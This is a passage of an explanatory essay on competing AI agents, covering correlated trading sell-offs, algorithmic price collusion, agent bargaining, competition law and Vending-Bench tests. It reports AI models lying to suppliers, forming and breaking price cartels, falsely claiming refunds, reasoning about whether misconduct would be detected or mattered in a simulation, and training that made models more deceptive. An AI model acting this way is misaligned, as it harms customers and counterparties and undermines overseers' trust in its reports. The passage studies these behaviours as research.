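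Agents can also react to each other's sales. If each sale prompts an average of half a sale more, one mistaken sale leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 sales in total. If each prompts 0.9 more, the total is 10. If each prompts 1 or more, selling continues until something outside the process stops it. The program in 2010 had a similar threshold of 11 changes of hands per contract. Nagaraj and Lee point out that agents may follow each other more closely under stress, so a group well below the threshold on a normal day could cross it in a crisis.

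A shared model is also an attractive target. If 50 funds use the same one, an attacker who finds a way to mislead it may be able to mislead all 50 with little more effort than it takes to mislead one. The attacker's reward grows with each new user, but each fund considers only its own losses when deciding how much to spend on protection. Nagaraj and Lee therefore expect funds to spend too little.

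They conclude that monitoring can't remove the shared risk, and that regulators should limit how much the financial system depends on any one model before something goes wrong. Limiting that dependence is sensible, but the claim about monitoring is less general than it sounds, because their proof concerns irreversible harm and assumes that no review can catch an irreversible action in time. That assumption makes the result unsurprising. Much of the damage in the flash crash was reversible. Prices recovered within about half an hour, after a safeguard had detected the fall and paused trading.

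There is some experimental evidence that copies of a model crowd together, as when Ezaki and colleagues' agents all chose the same server. Crowding should be less of a problem in markets because it changes the price. Each sale makes the shares cheaper, which should discourage the next seller and attract buyers. But that works only if agents treat a low price as a reason to buy. If a falling price triggers more selling, as it does with stop-loss orders, it makes the crowding worse.

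Firms would also give their agents different instructions, data and limits on risk. That might be enough to stop the agents from acting alike, as giving them distinct numbers was for some of the agents in the server experiment. So the correlation between real trading agents could be far from 0.2 in either direction, and Nagaraj and Lee call fitting their model to real data the central open problem. Regulators could first ask trading firms which models they use, then check whether firms with the same model tend to sell at the same moments. They would need to look especially at the worst days, since the fast traders of 2010 seemed harmless on the days before the crash.

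## Do rival pricing and bargaining agents compete or collude?

Programs that react quickly to one another can make prices collapse in financial markets, but in shops and other ordinary markets they can keep prices too high. A seller gains little from a price cut if every rival's software matches it within minutes.

In experiments, pricing agents often charge more than they would if they competed fully, even when nobody tells them to cooperate. There is less evidence of this from real markets. When agents bargain one to one, the main risk is that the side with the weaker agent gets a worse deal without noticing.

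### Why undercutting pays, and how a threat can stop it

Economists study price competition with a game named after Joseph Bertrand. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, and each pays £10 for it wholesale. Every day, 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Nobody will pay more than £20.

| Shop A's price | Shop B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
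|---|---|---|---|
| £20.00 | £20.00 | £500 | £500 |
| £19.99 | £20.00 | £999 | £0 |
| £19.99 | £19.98 | £0 | £998 |
| £10.01 | £10.01 | 50p | 50p |

A single owner of both shops would charge £20, the joint-profit price. But if both shops charge £20, A can almost double its profit by cutting its price by a penny. B then does better by undercutting A, and so on until the price is about £10, the competitive price. This is the equilibrium if the shops compete only once.

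Shops that compete every day can earn more. Suppose B responds to any cut by selling at £10 for one day and then going back to £20. A gains £499 on the day it undercuts and loses £500 the next day, so the cut no longer pays. Punishing A costs B a day's profit too, but if B did nothing, A would undercut again. Economists call this tacit collusion because the shops never have to discuss it.

The threat works better when rivals react quickly. If B takes a week to notice the cut, A gains £3,493, and B has to punish A for seven days to cancel that out. If B's software notices within a minute, A gains about 35p. The threat is weaker when there are more sellers. With four shops, each earns £250 a day at £20, so undercutting for a day gains £749, and the others need three days of punishment to make that unprofitable.

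### Programs that learn to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn such threats by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation. Here the situation was the two prices charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations and 3,375 values to learn. After each round, the program updated one of them:

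new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The last term lets a program learn that a price cut can be costly, because the rival may then charge less. The programs usually chose the price with the highest value, but sometimes chose one at random to explore, and did so less often over time.

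The two products were slightly different, so a firm could charge a little more than its rival without losing every customer. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the price that maximized joint profit was about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the joint maximum (100%). Across a wide range of settings, the programs' profits reached 70% to 90% on this scale.

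High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting pays. So Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, mostly within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't punish, profits stayed close to the competitive level. These results are strong evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high.

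Collusion weakened as the number of firms grew, but less than one might expect. The measure fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. When a rival entered and left the market at random, the measure also fell below 60%, and undercutting was profitable in a sizable share of cases.

The main objection is that the programs learned far too slowly. In a typical setting they took 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years at five minutes a round, and they set many prices at random during that time. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. But when they paired trained programs with new partners, the measure dropped from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, which could still mean months of poor profits. Training in advance therefore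 helps less than it does in Go, where most of what a program learns is useful against any opponent.

### Higher margins at German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

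The 28% rise mentioned earlier comes from this study. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote it, give other figures in a summary with the same title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They estimate that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all had adopted, compared with markets where none had. These are increases in margins, not pump prices, so a 40% rise for a station earning 8 cents a litre would add about 3 cents to the price.

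The pattern points to weaker competition. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. After every station in a market adopted the software, each became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. German rules require stations to disclose their prices, so the software can easily spot a cut.

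But the researchers couldn't see which stations used the software. They inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to competitors. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met that test.

Stations that choose to adopt may also differ from those that don't, so the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether a given station would. This works only if the brands made no other changes at the same time that affected margins. The data also don't show whether competing stations bought the same software, which matters for the legal questions below.

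### Language models that set prices

Language models largely avoid slow training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into almost the same market that Calvano and colleagues used, but for 300 rounds instead of hundreds of thousands. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody told them that their rival was also a program.

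All the agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The researchers then added one of two passages:

- The first told the agent to explore different strategies but to avoid actions that "undermine profitability".
- The second suggested trying risky or aggressive options, and pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more.

Neither passage mentions cooperating with a rival, and a shop owner could write either in good faith. Both led to prices above the competitive level in the 42 runs. The first led to much higher prices than the second, and to profits close to the joint maximum. The agents given the first passage already had the information that lower prices sell more, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

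Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents were avoiding price wars. To test this, they returned to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. When a rival cut its price, the agents also tended to cut theirs and then gradually raise them again over several rounds, as Calvano and colleagues' programs had.

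Fear of price wars is probably only part of the explanation. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans, only 239 mentioned a price war. The first passage also sometimes led agents to charge more than the price that maximizes the firms' combined profit, which looks more like a mistake than successful collusion. Customers pay too much either way, but a company has a reason to correct its prices only if they reduce its profit.

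Fish and colleagues got similar results with GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-4. Rivals can also collude without matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models divided the products among themselves, again without communicating.

#### When the agents can talk

Anthropic ran its own version of Bertrand's game, in which three to eight agents each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel for negotiating, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which customers. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

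When Anthropic then removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public list of what each was charging. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices could also result from competition. In the kettle example, the shops charge the same price both when they collude at £20 and when they compete at £10.01. Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were, so its evidence of collusion is much stronger for the agents with a private channel.

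In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues also saw agents coordinate in ways that resembled collusion, though they had no instructions to collude. The researchers conclude that safeguards on individual agents can't prevent this.

### Bargaining with a weaker agent

Collusion between sellers hurts their customers. In bargaining, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent face each other directly. A lower price benefits the buyer at the seller's expense, but both lose if a worthwhile deal falls through.

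In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. To see how much a weak agent costs the person it represents, they compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing. DeepSeek-R1 served as the strong agent, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones.

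| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average payment, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | 1.1% to 2.1% higher |
| Strong | Weak | 6.9% to 14.1% lower |

Sellers with weak agents therefore lost more than buyers with weak agents. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' losses as lost profit, but the percentages are of the price paid, so the effect on profit would be much larger. If a product normally sells for £100 and costs the seller £80, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from £20 to £6. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the most expensive items, such as property, dominate these figures.

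Some agents also ignored their instructions. The smallest Qwen model among the nine exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases and sold below cost in about 8%. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 1.7% and 0.5%. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. Agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budgets.

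#### Did the losers notice?

These were simulations with no real customers to survey, whereas Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real people and their belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents traded on their behalf without checking back with them. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

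For the same item, Opus earned sellers an average of $2.68 more than Haiku did and saved buyers $2.45. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once the researchers accounted for sellers' asking prices.

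The participants mostly didn't notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. When they gave these ratings, they had seen the results of all four runs but didn't know how the runs differed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

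Nobody lost money to a better agent, because people exchanged goods only for deals made in one of the all-Opus runs. They might have examined the deals more carefully if the runs with Haiku had also counted. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it charges more for Opus than for Haiku. But the company assigned the models at random, so the gap in deal prices is probably real. Someone who sells one bicycle cannot easily find out that a better agent would have got $27 more.

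#### Too many offers

An agent can also serve its principal badly by choosing the wrong seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or builders, asked them questions and paid for an order. Some models came very close to the best possible result for customers when a perfect search gave them the three best matches.

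Customers' agents did worse when they had more options. Going from 3 search results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. They also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave businesses 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

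Newer models may choose more carefully. If they don't, businesses will have a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food or lower prices, much as trading firms spend it on faster connections. Sellers could also exploit careless choices without agreeing to do so. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited shopping agents' biases.

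### What competition law forbids

Competition law mostly targets agreements between rivals. Clark and Ershov explain that in most countries, a company that adopts pricing software on its own does not break competition law, even if prices then rise. Courts and regulators look for communication between companies because it is hard to prove that high prices come from collusion.

The law therefore treats similar outcomes differently. If employees of rival companies agreed on minimum prices, as Anthropic's agents did, it would be ordinary price-fixing. Calvano and colleagues' programs never communicated, so there would be no agreement to prosecute. It is less clear who is responsible when agents make an agreement that their principals never asked for. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, warned companies in 2026 that "the model did it" is not an adequate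 defence of their compliance.

#### The RealPage case

Rivals can also coordinate through a company that serves them all, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. US prosecutors accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, of acting as such a hub by using confidential data from competing landlords to help them all charge more.

RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025). National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that the software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old, and it must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts. The Department of Justice adds that RealPage may not hold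 discussions among landlords about pricing strategies.

A judge in North Carolina has approved RealPage's settlement, WSOC-TV reports. Greystar and LivCor, two large landlords in the same case, settled separately. Because RealPage settled, the court never decided whether the company's software was illegal.

RealPage can keep selling its software, so the law firm Taft is partly right to argue in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that landlords can carry on mostly as before. But the software loses access to rivals' current confidential data, which was central to the government's case. The terms would not prevent the collusion in the experiments, where the programs and agents relied on prices that every seller could see.

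#### State laws on shared algorithms

Some US states have gone further. California's AB 325, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more companies use and that draw on competitors' data, even if those data are public. It bans using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans pressuring another company to adopt the prices the algorithm recommends. A New York law passed in 2025 bars landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords to recommend prices.

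These laws suit cases like RealPage, where many sellers use one service. They are harder to apply to two shops that each run their own agent. If both agents use the same language model but have different instructions, it isn't obvious that the shops share a pricing algorithm.

#### Telling punishment from competition

Regulators could look for collusion in the pricing programs themselves. Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators demand a company's program and test it in a simulated market. Clark and Ershov would flag programs that punish rivals' price cuts. But a shop that lowers its price after a rival does may just be competing, so regulators would need a way to tell punishment from ordinary competition.

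Calvano and colleagues' experiments suggest a test for collusion. When they forced one of two pricing programs to cut its price slightly, both programs then went even lower before gradually returning to their old high prices. An effort to keep customers would not easily explain why a program raised its price again while its rival's was still low. A regulator could force similar cuts and watch how prices respond.

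Such a test would be less reliable for language models. Fish and colleagues changed prices substantially by rewriting a few lines of the agents' instructions, so an agent that passes the test could behave differently after its owner makes an innocent edit.

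## Does competition make AI systems less honest?

Pricing programs can keep prices high without making false statements, but agents that negotiate in words can also lie. A negotiating agent that trusts everyone it deals with will lose its principal's money to cheats, but training it to beat them may teach it to cheat too.

An agent can doubt what a supplier tells it without lying to the supplier, but training that rewards only the final result can reward both. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives an example from a simulated business. Andon Labs is a company that tests how AI agents behave when they work for long periods without supervision. One agent, Claude Opus 5.5, was paying $1.35 for each soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched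 that price. The lie would save $350 on 1,000 sodas, and a developer who looked only at the bank balance would count that as good performance.

### A simulated year of selling drinks

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent finds suppliers online, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to exploit it, for example by changing the terms of an offer, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Under the agent's instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

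In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money, but each has its own score. Customers nearly always buy the cheapest option, so the agents have the same reasons as the two kettle shops to collude and to undercut one another.

The test contains no instructions to misbehave. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, compared the incentive to misbehave with the incentive to commit tax fraud, since somebody who gets away with it keeps more money. The original benchmark wasn't meant to study misconduct.

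Misconduct soon appeared anyway. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record for the solo test, averaging just over $8,000, and formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena, according to Futurism. Andon Labs then reported similar behaviour from two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Misconduct across the three models included falsely claiming to have paid refunds and using control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices.

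### Who won in July 2026?

The July round set Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the agents wrote to each other under human names. They knew that their rivals were AI models, but not which model was behind which name. They could also complain to "management", which always replied that it might or might not act, and never did.

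All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol then cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted in Reece (2026). It gave up one cent of a 65-cent profit on each bottle to take its rivals' customers, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report what it considered competition rather than fraud. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus.

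Opus broke 11 such agreements over all the runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus also proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games.

The number of broken agreements is a poor measure of dishonesty, though. An agent that joins many cartels has more chances to betray its partners than one that joins few. And breaking a price-fixing agreement betrays a rival but gives customers a lower price, as it did when Opus broke its word.

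The refunds are clearer evidence, because customers lost money. Over six games, Opus 5 paid them a total of $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and effort with no clear penalty.

Sol won the round anyway. The final balances were about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Some press reports wrongly give Opus 5's result in this contest as $11,182, which Andon Labs' leaderboard lists as its average when it ran a machine with no rivals. TechRepublic, for example, describes the figure as Opus 5's average from competitive operation, although the same article says that Sol won.

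Sol's $400 lead over a few Arena games could easily be luck, since Andon Labs gives Opus 5's solo average a margin of plus or minus $2,094. The result does show that refusing refunds and joining every cartel wasn't enough to win. It doesn't show that honesty is more profitable, especially since Sol was hardly honest with its rivals.

### What happened when Anthropic removed some training

Two months earlier, Anthropic had released Opus 4.8, which was more honest than the model before it but worse at business. Anthropic gave part of the reason in the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. It had removed training that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents" (quoted in Novak, 2026, *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*). Andon Labs thinks this training had contributed to both the dishonesty and the profits of earlier models.

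Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception or attempts to control competitors seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Price-fixing became less common but didn't disappear. In one game, Opus 4.8 joined a price-fixing agreement and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with price wars if they charged less than agreed.

Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership". It also paid honest suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did, because it bargained badly. In the Arena, it lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

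This looks like an example of the dilemma, but Anthropic removed training in business skills and training against hostile agents at the same time, so the comparison can't show which of them encouraged lying, or whether both did. Opus 4.8 also made mistakes that have little to do with trust, such as leaving its machine mostly empty and rewriting the same strategy notes about 100 times a run.

Some of Opus 4.8's losses may have come from a memory problem. At its highest reasoning setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its record of earlier events more than twice as often and probably lost more information. It did much better on a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. It also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, another Andon Labs test, which doesn't involve running a business, so the missing training is unlikely to explain everything.

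Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published twelve days after the company's report on Opus 4.8, describes a partial return to the old behaviour. Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that didn't exist, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model that started a cartel. Opus 4.8 joined when asked, but GPT-5.5 always refused.

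In another set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 sent about six times as many messages to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its messages was also about coordination than of Opus 4.8's.

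Fable 5 finished last in the Arena despite its misconduct, behind both the model that had joined its cartels and the one that had refused to. Opus 5 later made high profits and repeated the earlier pattern. Novak reports that scammers couldn't trick it out of money and that it invented quotes from competing suppliers.

### Can an agent win without lying?

The dilemma may be escapable, because GPT-5.5 is evidence that agents can resist cheats without lying. It cited real prices to suppliers, never joined a cartel, and beat both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the Arena. The model with the highest solo score in the September results also never lied, according to Andon Labs.

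| Model | Average solo balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, didn't collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, joined cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, didn't collude |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor, then broke it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused to collude |
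| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited real prices, refused to collude |

The balances come from solo runs, while the collusion took place in the Arena, so the table can't show how much money any particular lie earned. A highly capable model may also choose suppliers and prices so well that it has little need to lie. To measure how much money a model loses by being honest, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without a rule against lying.

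Opus 5.5 shows that collusion can fade while lying remains. It considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time. But in one run it took the prices it had paid its previous supplier, reduced them by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that it had been charged those amounts "for months". It had worked with the previous supplier for about three weeks. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number deliberately, which rules out ordinary mistakes of memory.

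GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. In its notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. In the Arena, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5. It averaged $10,530, compared with $7,930 for Grok 4.7 and $8,094 for Opus 5.5. All three earned more than the winner of the July round, so they evidently didn't need cartels to make money.

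The lies that Andon Labs quotes from Opus 5.5 come from solo runs, where no other agent was selling drinks nearby, so rivalry between sellers can't be the only cause. A profit target and a supplier who wants a higher price can be enough to lead an agent to lie.

### Training models to win an audience

The vending agents had already been trained when they competed, but competition can also change a model during training if developers reward it for beating alternatives. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with small open-weight models that wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Other language models played the customers, voters and readers, and chose the versions they preferred. Training then made the writing models more likely to produce the kind of text that had won.

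The writers became more persuasive and less truthful. These are the study's headline results:

| Task | Gain in success | Rise in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attracting attention | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

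This happened even though the models had instructions in their prompts to be truthful. Those instructions were evidently too weak to cancel out training that rewarded whatever the audience liked.

How common disinformation became depends on the starting rate as well as the percentage increase. A rise of 188.6% means that disinformation nearly tripled. If 1 post in 100 contained it at first, fewer than 3 in 100 would contain it after the rise, but if 20 in 100 did, most posts would. The social media result therefore isn't necessarily the most harmful, even though its percentage increase is the largest.

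The simulated audience also made lying easier than it often is in life. A customer who buys a jacket falsely described as waterproof finds out when it rains, and may return it and warn others. An audience that only compares two descriptions has no way to punish the false one. The experiment is good evidence about training on immediate approval, which many companies can measure cheaply, but weaker evidence about sellers who depend on repeat customers.

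### Competition that rewards safe behaviour

Competition can also make models safer. In the experiment described earlier, an attacking and a defending language model trained against each other, and the defender became much harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

The defender did well by responding safely to a hostile request, whereas the models in *Moloch's Bargain* did well by pleasing an audience that couldn't check their claims. A vending agent is scored on how much money it has at the end of the year, however it got it. If the score also subtracted any gains from false statements that a checker caught, the agent would have less reason to lie to suppliers. But it would then have a reason to tell lies that the checker misses, so the checker would need to keep improving.

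This kind of training also produces a skilled attacker. Developers can keep that model private and release only the defender, but a company that trains one agent both to detect tricks and to win negotiations can't separate those skills as easily. Opus 4.8's losses to scammers suggest why the company might be reluctant to drop the training entirely.

A simpler approach is to tell agents what they may not do. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of how AI managers treat other AI agents, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. This is compatible with El and Zou's result, because an instruction may work well on a finished model but fail if further training rewards the behaviour it forbids.

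### Did the models think it was only a game?

Petersson's benchmark is limited as evidence about real business because the agents often realised they were in a simulation, where their lies hurt nobody. Those lies may be like bluffing in poker, which people do without being dishonest in the rest of their lives. Vending-Bench also lets rivals discuss prices and trade, and its management never punished anyone.

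The models' recorded reasoning gives this objection some support. Before joining a cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it, then noted that the simulation allowed messages between competitors. Fable 5 judged it reasonable to skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Anthropic has told Claude that exploiting a mistake in a training environment is generally acceptable, but has also warned that such environments can be hard to tell from real use.

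But the models didn't assume that anything was allowed. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later proposed it in the same run, reasoning that it could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, before moving towards a similar arrangement. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. It would have had no reason to refuse if it had regarded the whole exercise as harmless play.

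Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoided the misconduct that was easiest to detect, rather than the misconduct that would do the most harm. That would be worrying, because a company might see good behaviour only where it checked. But one refusal to commit fraud is very little evidence for such a pattern, and Andon Labs warns against reading too much into a single test.

Awareness of the simulation can also make models look better than they are. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it suspected that the simulation might contain a penalty. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had refused, saying that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Both refusals would count equally in a tally of cartels, but an agent that refuses only because it fears a penalty may collude once it concludes that nobody is watching. In the July round, management's repeated failure to act gave the agents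 good reason to think so.

Real companies also have complaint systems that nobody enforces, so the agents' situation was less artificial than it sounds. In the best test, models would believe, correctly, that real people would gain or lose. Andon Labs has begun something close to this with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models think up their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. An early tally listed 15 businesses, including a maker of funeral programmes and a service called Santa Picked Up. Together they had made 12 sales, and all were losing money.

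## How do contests between machines escalate?

The vending agents' price wars and broken deals did limited damage. Contests become more dangerous when they escalate, with each side answering the other's last action with a stronger one. This can happen even if neither side's goal is to fight. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs pushed the price of a textbook above $23 million by following simple rules. In 2026, copies of the same AI model sabotaged one another because they had incompatible orders.

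### When reactions feed on each other

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War, as Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, recounts. His best-known model treats an arms race as two sides reacting to each other. A simplified version works in rounds. If *x* and *y* are the strengths of the two sides' latest moves, their next moves are:

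*x*′ = *ay* + *g*

*y*′ = *bx* + *h*

The multipliers *a* and *b* set how strongly each side reacts to the other. The constants *g* and *h*, which Richardson called grievances, are what each side would do even if the other did nothing.

Following one side for two rounds shows where this leads:

*x*″ = *a*(*bx* + *h*) + *g* = *abx* + (*ah* + *g*)

If the contest settles, *x* stops changing, so *x*″ = *x*. Solving for *x* gives the level at which it settles:

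*x* = (*ah* + *g*) / (1 − *ab*)

Every two rounds, the distance between *x* and this level is multiplied by *ab*. If *ab* is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero and the contest settles. If *ab* is above 1, the distance grows without limit.

Both sides start at zero in this table. If *a* and *b* are both 0.8 and *g* and *h* are both 1, each side settles at 1.8 / 0.36 = 5. If *a* and *b* are both 1.1 instead, the moves keep growing.

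| Round | Each side's move if *a* = *b* = 0.8 | Each side's move if *a* = *b* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 57.3 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1,163.9 |

After two rounds, an observer could hardly tell these contests apart.

Because only the product *ab* matters, one side can prevent runaway escalation by reacting weakly enough. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.4, the product is 0.8 and the contest settles. But the restrained side then ends up at 7, less than half its rival's level of 15.

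Adding a third side can also make a stable contest escalate. Suppose each side's move is 1 plus 0.6 times the sum of its rivals' last moves. With two sides, the moves settle at 2.5. With three, each side reacts to two rivals, so the moves grow by more than 20% a round.

The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* point out that even sides that would rather disarm can escalate. Suppose *a* and *b* are 1.1 again, but *g* and *h* are −1, so each side would cut back if the other did nothing. If both start at 9, their next moves are 8.9 and 8.79, and they keep falling, but if both start at 11, their next moves are 11.1 and 11.21, and they keep rising. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggression "is really only defensiveness".

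Lewis Fry Richardson tested his equations for arms races on the years before the First World War. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose by £5.6 million from 1909 to 1910 and by £50.3 million from 1912 to 1913. The yearly increase grew almost exactly in line with the total, as the model predicts for a runaway race.

That support is weak because it rests on four data points. Smith adds that pressures inside each country could have produced the same growth without any reaction to the other side. Later studies found little evidence that stable equations of this kind describe military spending. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both countries became nuclear powers.

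Richardson said his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". They are therefore a doubtful guide to how governments behave, but they describe a simple pricing program well.

### The $23 million book about flies

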